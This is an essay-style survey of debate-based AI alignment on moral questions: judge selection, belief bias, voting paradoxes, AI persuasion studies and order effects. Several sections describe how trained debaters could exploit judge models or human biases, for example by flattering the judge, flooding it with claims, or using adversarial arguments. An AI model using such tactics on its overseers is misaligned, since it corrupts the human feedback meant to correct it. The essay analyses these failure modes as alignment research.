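*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had three language models discuss 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In some discussions the models answered at the same time, and in others they took turns, in every possible order. The researchers examined which values the models appealed to and how speaking order affected whom they blamed. The rules of the discussion influenced the verdicts. If the same models blame different people for the same conflict under different rules, either at least one verdict is wrong or the case has no settled answer. It is hard to tell which without a human judge or some other standard.

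### Can argument correct a wrong moral sentiment?

In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. If one debater opens with a false claim that the judge believes, the other may have no reply that works. Their mathematical results suggest that above some threshold of judging ability, debate is limited only by the skill of the debaters. They left open whether people are above that threshold, and it is still an open question.

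One proposed experiment would take a subject on which people answering alone tend to be biased, then measure how the bias changes as a debate goes from one step to two or three. The choice between two cars in the airbag study would suit this test because the mistake is clear. With one step, a debater would recommend the car whose airbag poses no risk. With two, an opponent would point out that that car's drivers are nearly twice as likely to die in a serious accident. With three, the first debater would reply that nobody should have to trust an airbag that might kill them. If most people chose the safer car after two steps and still did after three, the debate would have overcome their bias.

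None of the debate experiments described above included this test or asked a human judge to decide a moral question. The COVID-19 study comes closest, since its judges had real opinions and some felt sure of them. It suggests that argument can correct mistaken convictions but usually fails when people are very confident. A moral sentiment may be harder to shift than a factual error. The study's debaters and consultants relied mainly on conflicting evidence and rarely tried to build rapport or tell stories. More evidence would do little to persuade a doctor who accepts all the facts and still feels that breaking the promise would be wrong.

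There is less doubt that AI can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI shifted opinions on policy 4.6 points further than elite human debaters did. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people weren't confident, AI was as persuasive about false claims as about true ones. So a study of moral debates shouldn't count every change of mind as a success. It would need to use questions where mistaken first reactions can be clearly told from sound ones, include judges who start with each, and report how many in each group changed their answer.

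## Choosing judges and combining their verdicts

Suppose two doctors judge the same debate about the sister. Both at first favour the patient, who is sitting in front of them, and Alice points this out. The first doctor imagines the sister in the patient's chair and reconsiders. The second resents Alice's comment and sides with Bob, who has been describing how frightened the patient looks.

A debater trained against the first judge would learn to win by exposing the judge's bias, while one trained against the second would learn to appeal to it and get better at doing so with practice. The second judge's verdicts could then end up more biased than the direct answers that debate was meant to improve.

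### The threshold idea

For this reason, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier that improves the verdicts of strong judges and worsens those of weak ones. If so, debate would work only for judges above some threshold of ability. Ability here includes a willingness to change one's mind. One of Irving and Askell's weak judges accepts misleading evidence for a favoured view and won't listen to reasons for doubting it.

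Irving and Askell call the threshold only an intuition. Debate might neither clearly work nor clearly fail for a wide middle range of judges. The threshold could also vary so much between questions that even quite strong judges fall below it on many of them.

The doctor's threshold seems likely to vary by question. The same doctor might readily accept a correction about who is in the room but refuse to reconsider anything about promises. The COVID-19 study gives some support for a wide middle range. Debate corrected judges less often the surer they were of a wrong answer, but the decline was gradual and didn't look like a threshold. However, the debaters in that study hadn't trained against those judges, and the threshold concerns what debaters learn to do during training.

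### Belief bias

One well-studied weakness in judges is belief bias, or judging an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019), in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, give the example of an argument that cigarettes must be healthy because they come from plants and anything that comes from a plant is healthy. The conclusion follows from the premises, but many people say it doesn't. If "salads" replaces "cigarettes", far more people accept the same logic.

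People also accept bad logic when they believe the conclusion. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* gives this example: no addictive things are inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. People often accept this argument, but if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, the premises could be true and the conclusion would be false. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that participants in an experiment by Evans and colleagues accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

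People disagree about political and moral conclusions, so they make different mistakes when judging arguments for them. Gampa and colleagues gave 924 visitors to a psychology website 16 arguments with conclusions such as "Abortion is not murder" and "Marijuana should be illegal". Participants had to assume that the premises were true and say whether the conclusion followed, and they were right 73% of the time. Liberals and conservatives were each better at spotting flawed arguments for the other side's conclusions. The researchers found this belief bias on both sides again in a nationally representative sample.

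The cause of the mistakes is less clear. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier finding that belief may not affect how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones, and that the apparent effect may come from unsuitable statistical methods. People might instead set a lower bar for calling an argument valid when they like its conclusion. The cause makes little difference to Alice, since she and Bob argue for opposite conclusions and a lower bar for Bob still puts her at a disadvantage.

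These experiments also differ from debate because a judge in a debate shouldn't assume that the premises are true. If the doctor has good reason to think a conclusion is false, an argument for it probably contains a mistake, and it makes sense to look harder for one. *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation* uses probability theory to argue that, under certain conditions, it is rational to give less weight to arguments against one's own view. So a designer shouldn't reject every judge who is hard to persuade. But a reflex about confidentiality can feel just as certain to the doctor as a well-founded belief.

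### Selecting and training judges

A designer could screen candidates with arguments like the one about cigarettes. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a test with four pairs of arguments. In one argument of each pair, logic and belief point to the same answer, and in the other they conflict. A person's bias score goes up by one for each pair in which they get only the argument with the conflict wrong. Someone who gets both wrong may be bad at logic, but the test doesn't count that as bias.

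Picking intelligent people probably isn't enough. Cognitive ability partly predicts belief bias on tests like this one, but *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* reports that intelligence barely predicts how strongly people favour their own opinions when evaluating evidence. A candidate might also reason well about cigarettes but badly about abortion, so the test should include subjects on which the candidate has strong views.

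Short training hasn't removed the bias either. In their second study, Gampa and colleagues taught 1,489 people the basics of logic and gave them four practice arguments with immediate feedback. The participants still showed belief bias on political arguments. *“My-side bias” makes it difficult for us to see the logic* (Jarrett, 2018) describes a study of 387 people in Slovakia and Poland, mostly university students, who judged 36 arguments, some of them about abortion. Their views on abortion had a modest effect on their answers, which was larger among those with experience or training in logic. The researchers weren't sure why. The training may have made people more confident in accepting arguments that suited them, or people who choose to study logic may differ from others in other ways. Neither study tested a long course in judging debates.

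Irving and Askell are more hopeful because of research on forecasting. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found that some amateurs, called "superforecasters", predicted world events significantly better than their peers and many professionals, and stayed accurate for years. Much of their success came from methods that improve with practice, and they did even better in teams. Brief training in probability also made forecasters in general more accurate, even one or two years later. Irving and Askell propose a similar search for "superjudges", people whose verdicts would reliably reward honest debaters. Researchers could find such people, train them or assemble them into teams.

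A forecaster eventually learns whether the predicted event happened, but the doctor gets no comparable feedback on whether silence was right. Irving and Askell would therefore start with questions whose answers the researchers know and the judge doesn't, then move on to harder, value-laden ones. This only works if skill at judging carries over from one subject to another. They list that as an open question and note that expertise often doesn't.

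A superjudge who catches human liars may also fail to catch AI systems that lie. Human debaters may lie badly because they dislike lying or have had little practice, so the honest side could win for reasons that wouldn't apply to a trained AI. A commenter in the forum thread *[Link] OpenAI on why we need social scientists* said that advanced AIs will probably have different strengths from humans, so the debate format that works best between people may not work best between machines.

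There may also be too few superjudges. Irving and Askell can't rule out needing tens of thousands of people for tens of millions of short interactions, such as judging a debate. They suggest giving better judges more weight or a supervisory role. A designer could also train a judge model on the best judges' verdicts. That model would need its own test for belief bias, because *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* found that beliefs about the subject matter affect models' reasoning too.

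### What makes someone a good judge?

In a debate about a physics puzzle with a known answer, a good judge is one who picks that answer. When no answer is known, Irving and Askell suggest comparing a candidate judge's verdicts with those of other judges, of people who had more time to think, or of experts. They warn that any such filter could bias the choice of judges. The danger is greater on moral questions, because all three comparisons reward candidates for agreeing with other people.

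Suppose a hospital is choosing judges from 100 candidates. Half think that a doctor must never break a confidence, and half think that preventing serious harm can justify it. The hospital's ethics committee, which agrees with the second group, grades the candidates on ten past cases. If 20% of the first group and 80% of the second pass, the hospital gets 10 judges from the first group and 40 from the second. Four-fifths of the judges then hold the committee's view before hearing any debates, even though the committee may sincerely believe that it selected for good judgement.

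Some tests don't depend on which verdict a candidate reaches. One gives the candidate the doctor's case twice, with a different person in the consulting room each time, and checks whether the verdict changes. Another checks whether candidates understand arguments they reject. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* found that liberals and conservatives generally agree on which moral arguments apply to which opinions. A designer could ask a candidate how well an argument fits an opinion the candidate opposes, then compare the answer with ratings on which both sides agree. This would exclude someone who can't see why confidentiality matters, but not someone who can and would still warn the sister. The test might partly select for skill with words, since people with high and low verbal ability differed notably on which arguments apply.

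Neither test shows how much weight the promise deserves. Irving and Askell cite Graham and colleagues' argument that people differ politically because they weigh the same basic moral considerations differently. Two judges could follow every argument and answer consistently, yet still disagree about the sister. Testing their skill wouldn't settle whose judgements should count, so somebody has to decide, and the patient, the sister and the doctor might each name different people.

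Irving and Askell mostly write about aligning an AI with a single person, because they think that is already hard. A social scientist in the same forum thread objected that their research could produce an average across cultures that represents none of them and isn't a compromise they would all accept. If half the judges come from communities that treat a diagnosis as the family's business and half from communities that treat it as the patient's alone, an averaged model would give an uncertain answer about the sister, even though hardly anyone in either community would be unsure.

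### Eleven judges instead of one

Adding judges can help even when none of them is especially good. Condorcet's jury theorem applies to votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If the judges decide independently and each has the same better-than-50% chance of being right, the majority is more likely to be right than any single judge.

With 11 judges, the majority is right whenever at least six are. If each is right 60% of the time, the chance of this is the sum of C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ for k from 6 to 11, where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 11. The total is about 75%. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of judges and their accuracy.

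| Each judge is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 75% | 98% |
| 40% of the time | 25% | 2% |

Irving and Askell point out that majority voting, like debate, can make weak judgements worse. If a hospital enlarges its panel without knowing whether the judges are right more than half the time, it could make its training data much worse.

The calculation also assumes that the judges make mistakes independently. Suppose that half of all questions trigger a reflex that all 11 judges share. On those questions each judge is right only 30% of the time, and on the rest each is right 90% of the time. Each judge's average accuracy is still 60%. But the majority is right about 8% of the time on the first half and almost always on the second, so the panel is right about 54% of the time overall, which is worse than a single judge.

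Panels with mixed political views should share fewer mistakes. In *When political ideology undermines logical reasoning*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Anup Gampa suggests that liberals and conservatives should evaluate each other's arguments, because people recognise flaws more easily in their opponents' logic. On a mixed panel, every argument would have at least one judge motivated to find its flaws. The judges would need to tell each other what they had found, because in a simple vote their opposite errors would at best cancel out. Mixing political views also doesn't correct a reflex that both sides share, and sympathy for whoever is in the room may well be one.

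The doctor's question also probably has no single correct answer. If the right answer is what a judge would endorse after reflection, it may differ from judge to judge. Suppose that, after reflection, seven of the 11 would warn the sister and four would not. None of the four would be mistaken, and a larger panel would only measure the split more precisely.

### When majorities contradict themselves

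Voting can cause trouble even if every judge reasons perfectly. Suppose three judges consider two claims about the doctor's case and the conclusion that follows if both are true.

| Judge | Warning the sister would prevent serious harm | Preventing serious harm justifies breaking the promise | The doctor should warn her |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
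| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The second judge thinks the promise binds the doctor whatever happens. The third would break it to prevent serious harm, but doesn't think screening would help the sister much. Each judge is consistent, but as a group they accept each claim by two votes to one and reject the conclusion by the same margin. This is the discursive dilemma, and a larger panel divided in the same proportions would face it too.

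The result therefore depends on what the panel votes on. If the panel votes on the smaller questions in an amplification tree and its majority answers are combined, the verdict is that the doctor should warn the sister, but if the same panel votes on the final verdict after a debate, the majority says the doctor should stay silent. A model trained on both kinds of vote would be given contradictory verdicts on the same case.

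Irving described this difficulty to the Future of Life Institute as a question of whether people should reflect or vote first. They could each reflect until their views settle and then vote, or they could watch a debate and vote on who won. He thinks voting before reflection is philosophically odd, because a group of rational people can vote for an irrational set of claims, as the three judges did. Reflecting first makes the result depend more on the individuals. Someone who reflects for a very long time might reach a terrible conclusion, and Irving said picking the wrong person could be disastrous.

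Whether the judges vote or reflect first can change the verdict on the sister. If they vote now, they will decide two to one not to warn her. If they reflect first, the third judge may learn that screening would probably catch a tumour early, and would then agree with the first judge on everything. The panel would then vote two to one to warn her, and its votes would no longer conflict.

Reflection resolves the dilemma here only because the third judge was wrong about a fact. If the judge's doubt had been moral, for instance about whether harm counts as serious when the sister could seek a test herself, it might have survived any amount of reflection. Irving expects a hybrid of the two orders to be necessary, but he doesn't know what it would look like. He sees this as an area where technical AI safety work mixes with policy.

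### Seeking agreement or keeping disagreement visible

A group could look for a statement that most of its members accept instead of counting votes. Tessler and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, to find such statements. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), it uses one language model to write candidate statements from participants' opinions and another to predict how far participants would endorse them. Participants then criticise the result, and the system revises it. In a large UK study, more than 56% of participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. The statements also took account of dissenting views.

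That is a modest majority, and it measures which statement people liked better, not whether it was right. The Habermas Machine also doesn't give participants any information. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes it as looking for common ground among people who are already informed. If a group wrongly believed that screening was useless, the system might produce a well-liked statement based on that mistake, which a debate beforehand could help prevent.

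People may also accept a statement without endorsing it on reflection. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines common ground as what participants accept for the purposes of the conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. A group discussing the doctor's case might agree that clinics should tell patients before a genetic test that at-risk relatives may learn the result. That policy is probably good, and people who disagree about this patient could all support it. But it doesn't settle whether to warn the sister, and a model trained on it would learn nothing about the disagreement.

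Some critics object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe (2025), who notes that Habermas himself didn't argue that deliberation should aim at consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández (2025), who argues that the choice of what to optimise, the training data and the method of combining opinions all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. The designer of a mediator, like the hospital's ethics committee, can influence the result before anyone discusses the case.

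Other methods keep the disagreement visible. Pol.is, which *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts with the Habermas Machine, collects votes on short statements and groups people who vote alike. Fish and colleagues (2025) select a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. If 60% of a group would warn the sister, 30% would keep the promise and 10% would leave the decision to a court, a set of ten statements might include six for the first view, three for the second and one for the third. AI mediation can also identify the differences that a group recognises as legitimate and leave them to a later vote or negotiation, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*

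For training, a record of the disagreement seems more useful than a single agreed statement. Irving and Askell want an AI to recognise when a question depends on disagreements between people, and it can't learn this from data that show only the consensus. Gathering such a record takes people's time. *Habermolt* points out that AI mediators can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them, which raises the same problem as a judge model, since each representative has to predict what its person would say about cases that person has never considered.

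## Telling reflection apart from persuasion

Suppose the doctor at first favours silence, hears Alice and Bob argue, and decides to warn the sister. Perhaps Alice mentioned regular screening, which the doctor hadn't known about, and asked what the doctor would say if the sister were the patient. Or perhaps Alice read out a letter from a woman dying of the same cancer, and the doctor could no longer bear to stay silent. The verdict is the same either way, so a judge model trained on it will learn to reward both kinds of argument.

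Reflection is a change of view that comes from considering the relevant facts, arguments and cases. Persuasion, in the narrow sense used here, is a change that comes from something else, such as a speaker's confidence, the order of the cases or the number of claims. Either can happen with or without emotion. A doctor may learn something from an emotional letter that she couldn't learn from a survival rate, and a calm doctor may be swayed by the length of a list of statistics. Nobody can observe the difference directly, so a designer needs tests for it, and the obvious tests all fail in some cases.

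### Would the judge approve of the cause?

One test is to ask the doctor whether they approve of how their verdict changed. Many doctors would approve of the letter, because it made them picture what silence could lead to. But suppose Alice tested 500 letters on a judge model and chose the one that changed the most verdicts. Even though every word of it is true, a doctor who learned how it was chosen would probably want to know what the other 499 women wrote before trusting the change.

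So the test depends on the doctor knowing what caused the change, and people often don't know. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, showed this with a very early version of ChatGPT. They asked it whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for it and sometimes against it. They gave people one of its answers along with a trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path.

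The advice shifted people's judgements in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. It had almost the same effect whether or not people knew it came from a chatbot. Afterwards, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. But the judgements they thought they would have made still depended on which advice they had read. Only 67% thought other participants would have judged the same without advice. The researchers analysed only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who correctly identified both the advice and its source.

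Later studies also found that moral advice from AI influences people, though not in every case. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found that ChatGPT's advice influenced people about as much as expert advice did, but that decisions based on negative emotions were harder to shift. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries trusted human advisers more than AI but still tended to move towards the AI's advice.

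None of this settles whether people weigh the AI's reasons or defer to it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, investigated this using everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his uncle a laptop for $200, then learns he could get $300 online. Participants who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read altruistic advice. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, and telling half the participants that it came from a philosopher made no difference.

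In the next experiment, people first asked an AI their own questions. It gave half of them absurd answers, such as suggesting interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work. Its later advice on a moral dilemma persuaded these people just as much as it persuaded those who had received sensible answers. In a final experiment, the AI gave good reasons, no reasons or ridiculous reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons, and ridiculous ones may have made the advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer case by case, whenever the advice seems good enough.

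The doctor might therefore sincerely believe that Alice's reasons caused a change that her recommendation alone would have produced. Debate has an advantage over advice here because the doctor can't defer to both systems when they recommend opposite things, but the doctor can still defer to whichever one sounds more like an expert.

### Does the change survive the other side's case?

A designer could also let Bob reply and see whether the doctor returns to their original view. If Alice's letter persuaded the doctor, Bob might read a letter from a woman whose family cut her off after a doctor revealed her diagnosis. A view that survives the best opposing case seems more likely to rest on good reasons.

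However, the result depends on how well Bob argues. Suppose the doctor has rightly noticed a bias towards whoever is in the consulting room. If Bob is a much better speaker than Alice and talks the doctor out of that insight, the improvement fails the test. If Bob argues badly, a change that Alice got by trickery will pass.

Persuaders can differ greatly in skill, as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* shows. Its four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, tested persuasion on 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a stance on UK policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Among those who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

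The AI's advantage over even elite debaters seems to come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

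In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI increased the average gift by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

These questions were about policy and charity, not moral dilemmas, although moral views presumably influenced some of the answers. The conversations also had no opponent, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. But they do show how many claims an opponent may have to answer. If Alice makes 37 claims and Bob has room to answer five, the doctor may keep the new view only because Bob left most of Alice's case unanswered.

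Most of the effect on people's attitudes also disappeared with time. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A verdict recorded at the end of a debate may therefore reflect a view the doctor won't hold by the following year. But fading alone doesn't prove that people were tricked, because they also forget good reasons.

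### Does the order matter?

A judge's view is path-dependent if it still depends on the order of the cases and arguments after the judge has considered them all. Few people would defend a moral view by saying they happened to hear one example before another. Path dependence is therefore a sign that something other than reasons produced the view.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether training in philosophy keeps the order of moral cases from influencing people's judgments. They gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of cases in different orders. One pair was two trolley cases, one about switching the trolley to another track and the other about pushing a man in front of it. People who saw the pushing case first mostly condemned pushing and then judged switching about as harshly. People who saw the switching case first often accepted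 switching but still condemned pushing. The order affected philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's.

The order also seemed to affect which principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. Many philosophers explain the difference between the trolley cases by the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) describes how the experiment ordered two pairs of cases so that participants would tend to judge the cases in each pair either alike or differently. When the order favoured judging them alike, 28% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 70% when it favoured judging them differently. Among those with a PhD and a background in ethics, the figures were 29% and 62%. All of the philosophers had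 seen every case by the time they answered, so differences in what they knew about the cases can't explain the gap.

That result is uncertain because a larger experiment did not reproduce it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 59% endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

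The order effect on the cases themselves did hold up. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated switching the trolley (the Switch case) 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Philosophers who specialised in ethics were no less affected by the order than the rest. When Switch came first, 26% of them gave the two trolley cases the same rating, and when it came second, 56% did. In a majority vote, these specialists would therefore judge the cases different in the first order and equivalent in the second.

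Wording mattered even more than order. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. A safe programme saves 200 for certain, and a risky one has a one in four chance of saving everybody. The risky programme was chosen by 32% of philosophers when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and by 79% when the same options were described by how many would die.

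Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tried to get people to reflect. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long to answer, but order and wording affected them just as much as the other participants. Still, a minute or two alone with a trolley problem is a weak form of reflection, and nobody argued with these participants or told them that the order might be influencing them.

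The doctor could be path-dependent in the same way. Most doctors probably feel sure that they should keep the secret of the teenager who takes drugs at parties, and equally sure that they should warn the coworker whom a patient plans to poison. They are less sure about the sister. A doctor who considers the teenager first may, for consistency, keep the secret in the sister's case too, and later treat the poisoner as an exception. A doctor who starts with the poisoner may decide that preventing serious harm matters more than secrecy, warn the sister, and treat the teenager as the exception. Both doctors have considered the same three cases and hold consistent views, but they disagree about the sister. Alice may therefore be able to determine the verdict if she can choose which comparison the doctor hears first.

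The order of the cases should sometimes make a temporary difference. The poisoner's case may teach a doctor that promises of secrecy have limits, and a doctor who hasn't reached it yet can't have learned that from it. A fair comparison uses doctors who have seen all the cases and had a chance to revise their earlier verdicts. If they still disagree, they may have reached two views that are equally stable on reflection, and then no test can pick out the right one. Agreement doesn't prove that the doctors reflected, because a reflex such as sympathy for the person in the room could produce the same verdict in every order.

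### When thinking itself changes the answer

Asking people for reasons can shift their moral judgements in a consistent direction. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports three experiments by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski, with 165, 249 and 503 participants. Each participant judged 48 dilemmas, which varied in their costs and benefits and in whether a moral norm such as "do not lie" or "help those in need" applied. The researchers told some participants to think about reasons for their answers and others to go with their intuitions.

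In all three experiments, thinking about reasons made people's answers follow moral norms more closely, but sensitivity to costs and benefits increased in only one. Extra time didn't explain the change, and it didn't appear in people who thought carefully about their intuitions instead of their reasons.

This is a hard case for the approval test, because nearly everyone approves of thinking about reasons. The participants may have noticed moral considerations that they had overlooked. But norms may also be easier to put into words than other considerations, so people who have to give reasons end up giving norms. The researchers didn't control which reasons people thought about, so we can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right. Debate could also favour whatever is easy to say, because debaters have to put everything into words. In the doctor's case it's unclear which side would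 benefit, since "keep your promises" and "warn people in danger" are equally easy to say.

### Arguments nobody has met before

The experiments so far used familiar kinds of argument. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai worries about what more capable AI systems could do to people's values, even by accident. Machine-learning systems often fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered specifically to cause a mistake, and they tend to fail when conditions differ from those in training. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems. *Human safety problem*, a wiki page on the idea, quotes a comparison of humans to a badly designed AI that is safe only in the sense of "having passed certain tests for a very narrow distribution of inputs."

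The worry about debate is that training searches for arguments that win. Suppose one argument in a million would get the doctor to accept a conclusion that the doctor would reject after a month's thought. Another person would probably never find such an argument, but a system that tries ten million arguments against a judge model will find about ten, and training will reward it for using them. The doctor may not notice anything wrong, because noticing would require the same judgement that has failed. The system could do this without intending any harm, while sincerely looking for the answer that people find most convincing.

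The analogy isn't exact. Human reasoning has worked well in physics and mathematics, which are far from the conditions in which it evolved, but those fields have experiments and proofs that can expose a convincing mistake.

People do have a partial defence, because gut feeling and explicit reasoning can check each other, as when someone rejects an elegant argument for killing innocent people. This defence fails when both go wrong in the same direction, for example if a letter moves the doctor's feelings while a misleading statistic satisfies the doctor's reasoning. It is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of debate. A doctor who treats every uneasy feeling as a warning will never change the reflex about confidentiality, but one who learns to ignore such feelings will be easier to persuade with a bad argument.

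We don't yet know how serious the problem is. The persuasion experiments above gave existing models suitable instructions but did not train them against their listeners' moral judgements, as debate would.

### What an opponent and a word limit can do

The most important reply to Dai from debate's defenders is that Alice has an opponent. If Alice picked the letter out of 500, Bob can say so and read out a more typical one. If Alice began with the poisoner because it makes secrecy look bad, Bob can bring up the teenager. This works only if Bob can find out what Alice did, and the choice of letter might be visible only in Alice's training, which neither Bob nor the doctor can inspect.

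The designer can also keep statements short, and direct evidence suggests that this reduces persuasion. One experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* limited the AI to about the length and speed of elite debaters' writing. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its effect on people's attitudes fell by 4.2 points. With these limits, the AI was no more persuasive than debaters who had lost to it earlier and then spent two four-hour sessions practising against it and studying its replies.

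But those debaters were the most persuasive humans in the study and moved people by almost 10 points, so the restricted AI was still very persuasive. A word limit removes the advantage of saying more, but a single sentence can still persuade people for the wrong reason. The limit also shortens honest arguments. Alice may need several sentences to explain why the clinic's policy matters, while Bob needs only one to say that the doctor gave their word.

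Finally, because debate is zero-sum, any trick that changes the odds gives one debater a reason to object. Suppose Alice defends the answer that the doctor would endorse on reflection, and each debater can either argue plainly or tell a heartbreaking story. The table gives invented figures for Alice's chance of winning.

| | Bob argues plainly | Bob tells a story |
|---|---|---|
| Alice argues plainly | 70% | 40% |
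| Alice tells a story | 85% | 55% |

Each debater does better by telling a story, whatever the other does, so both will tell one. The better answer will then win 55% of the time instead of 70%. Alice would gain if the doctor ignored both stories, so she has a reason to point out the tactic, even though she is using it too.

But objecting is risky. Suppose Alice's chance returns to 70% if the doctor accepts the point, but drops to 35% if the doctor is offended by the idea that stories could influence a professional. She should then object only if the doctor will accept the point more than 57% of the time (0.20 ÷ 0.35). If the judge is likely to take offence, both debaters will keep telling stories.

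### When neither side wants to object

The replies are weakest when both debaters benefit from the same flaw in the judge. If the doctor takes pride in keeping secrets, for example, both may defend silence and compete to praise the doctor's loyalty. The game is still zero-sum, but a debater who pointed out that the doctor was judging out of pride would damage their own answer as much as their opponent's.

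Training that teaches each system what the judge likes is enough to cause this, even if the two systems don't cooperate or intend it. More skill won't help, since a better debater will be better at recognising when an objection won't win over the judge.

A designer can prevent this failure by requiring the debaters to defend different answers. One of them then has to argue for warning the sister, and has good reason to question the doctor's pride. But a debater may have to defend an answer it would not have chosen, which weakens the original incentive to look for the best answer. Debaters on opposite sides can also still share a style. Both may flatter the doctor, sound more certain than they are, or tell stories that neither will give up. A rule against a particular trick can help, as the word limit did with volume, but the designer has to recognise the trick before writing the rule.

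## Training a model on the verdicts and stating its principles

Suppose a hospital has chosen its judges, banned the tricks it knows about, and collected verdicts on the sister's case and several thousand others. Nobody can hold a debate every time a doctor faces such a question, so a designer trains a model to give the verdicts directly. The model can learn only from its training data, and a verdict contains far less information than the deliberation behind it.

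### What each scheme trains

Amplification trains an answerer to imitate the assisted human, along with H′, the model that stands in for the human. Both learn by copying.

In debate, the judge model also learns by copying human verdicts, but the debaters learn by trial and error what makes it vote for them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving and colleagues assume that judging a debate is easier than debating, so the judge model can be less capable than the debaters and should need less data. A designer can test the judge model by showing the same debates to it and to a person and counting how often their verdicts match.

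A good result on that test may not last. Suppose the judge model agrees with the doctor on 97% of debates before the debaters start training. Alice then tries ten lines of argument, each with an independent 3% chance of winning over the model but not the doctor. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, and training will reward Alice for using any that does. The designer therefore has to keep collecting human verdicts on the debaters' latest arguments.

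Amplification also records more of what the human did than debate does. It records every subquestion and how the human used each answer, whereas in debate one verdict covers the whole exchange. If Alice wins after six statements, training reinforces all six, including any that the doctor ignored or disliked. Irving and colleagues consider asking the judge to score each pair of statements separately, but note that an amateur can see who won a game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes. A doctor may likewise be sure about warning the sister but unsure which of Alice's statements settled the question.

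### What a verdict leaves out

A vote for Alice could mean that the doctor found the case obvious or could barely decide. Irving and colleagues mention that judges could instead give Alice a score between −1 and 1, with Bob receiving the opposite. They suggest this to discourage a losing debater from risking a wild argument, but the scores would also show how close the doctor found the decision, though not the reasons for it.

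Guessing an annotator's reason from their choice alone is risky. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply asks the user to rephrase the problem in English. A longer reply asks what the two odd words mean. An annotator preferred the longer reply and explained in a note that the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive. Anyone who saw only the choice might conclude instead that the annotator likes detail.

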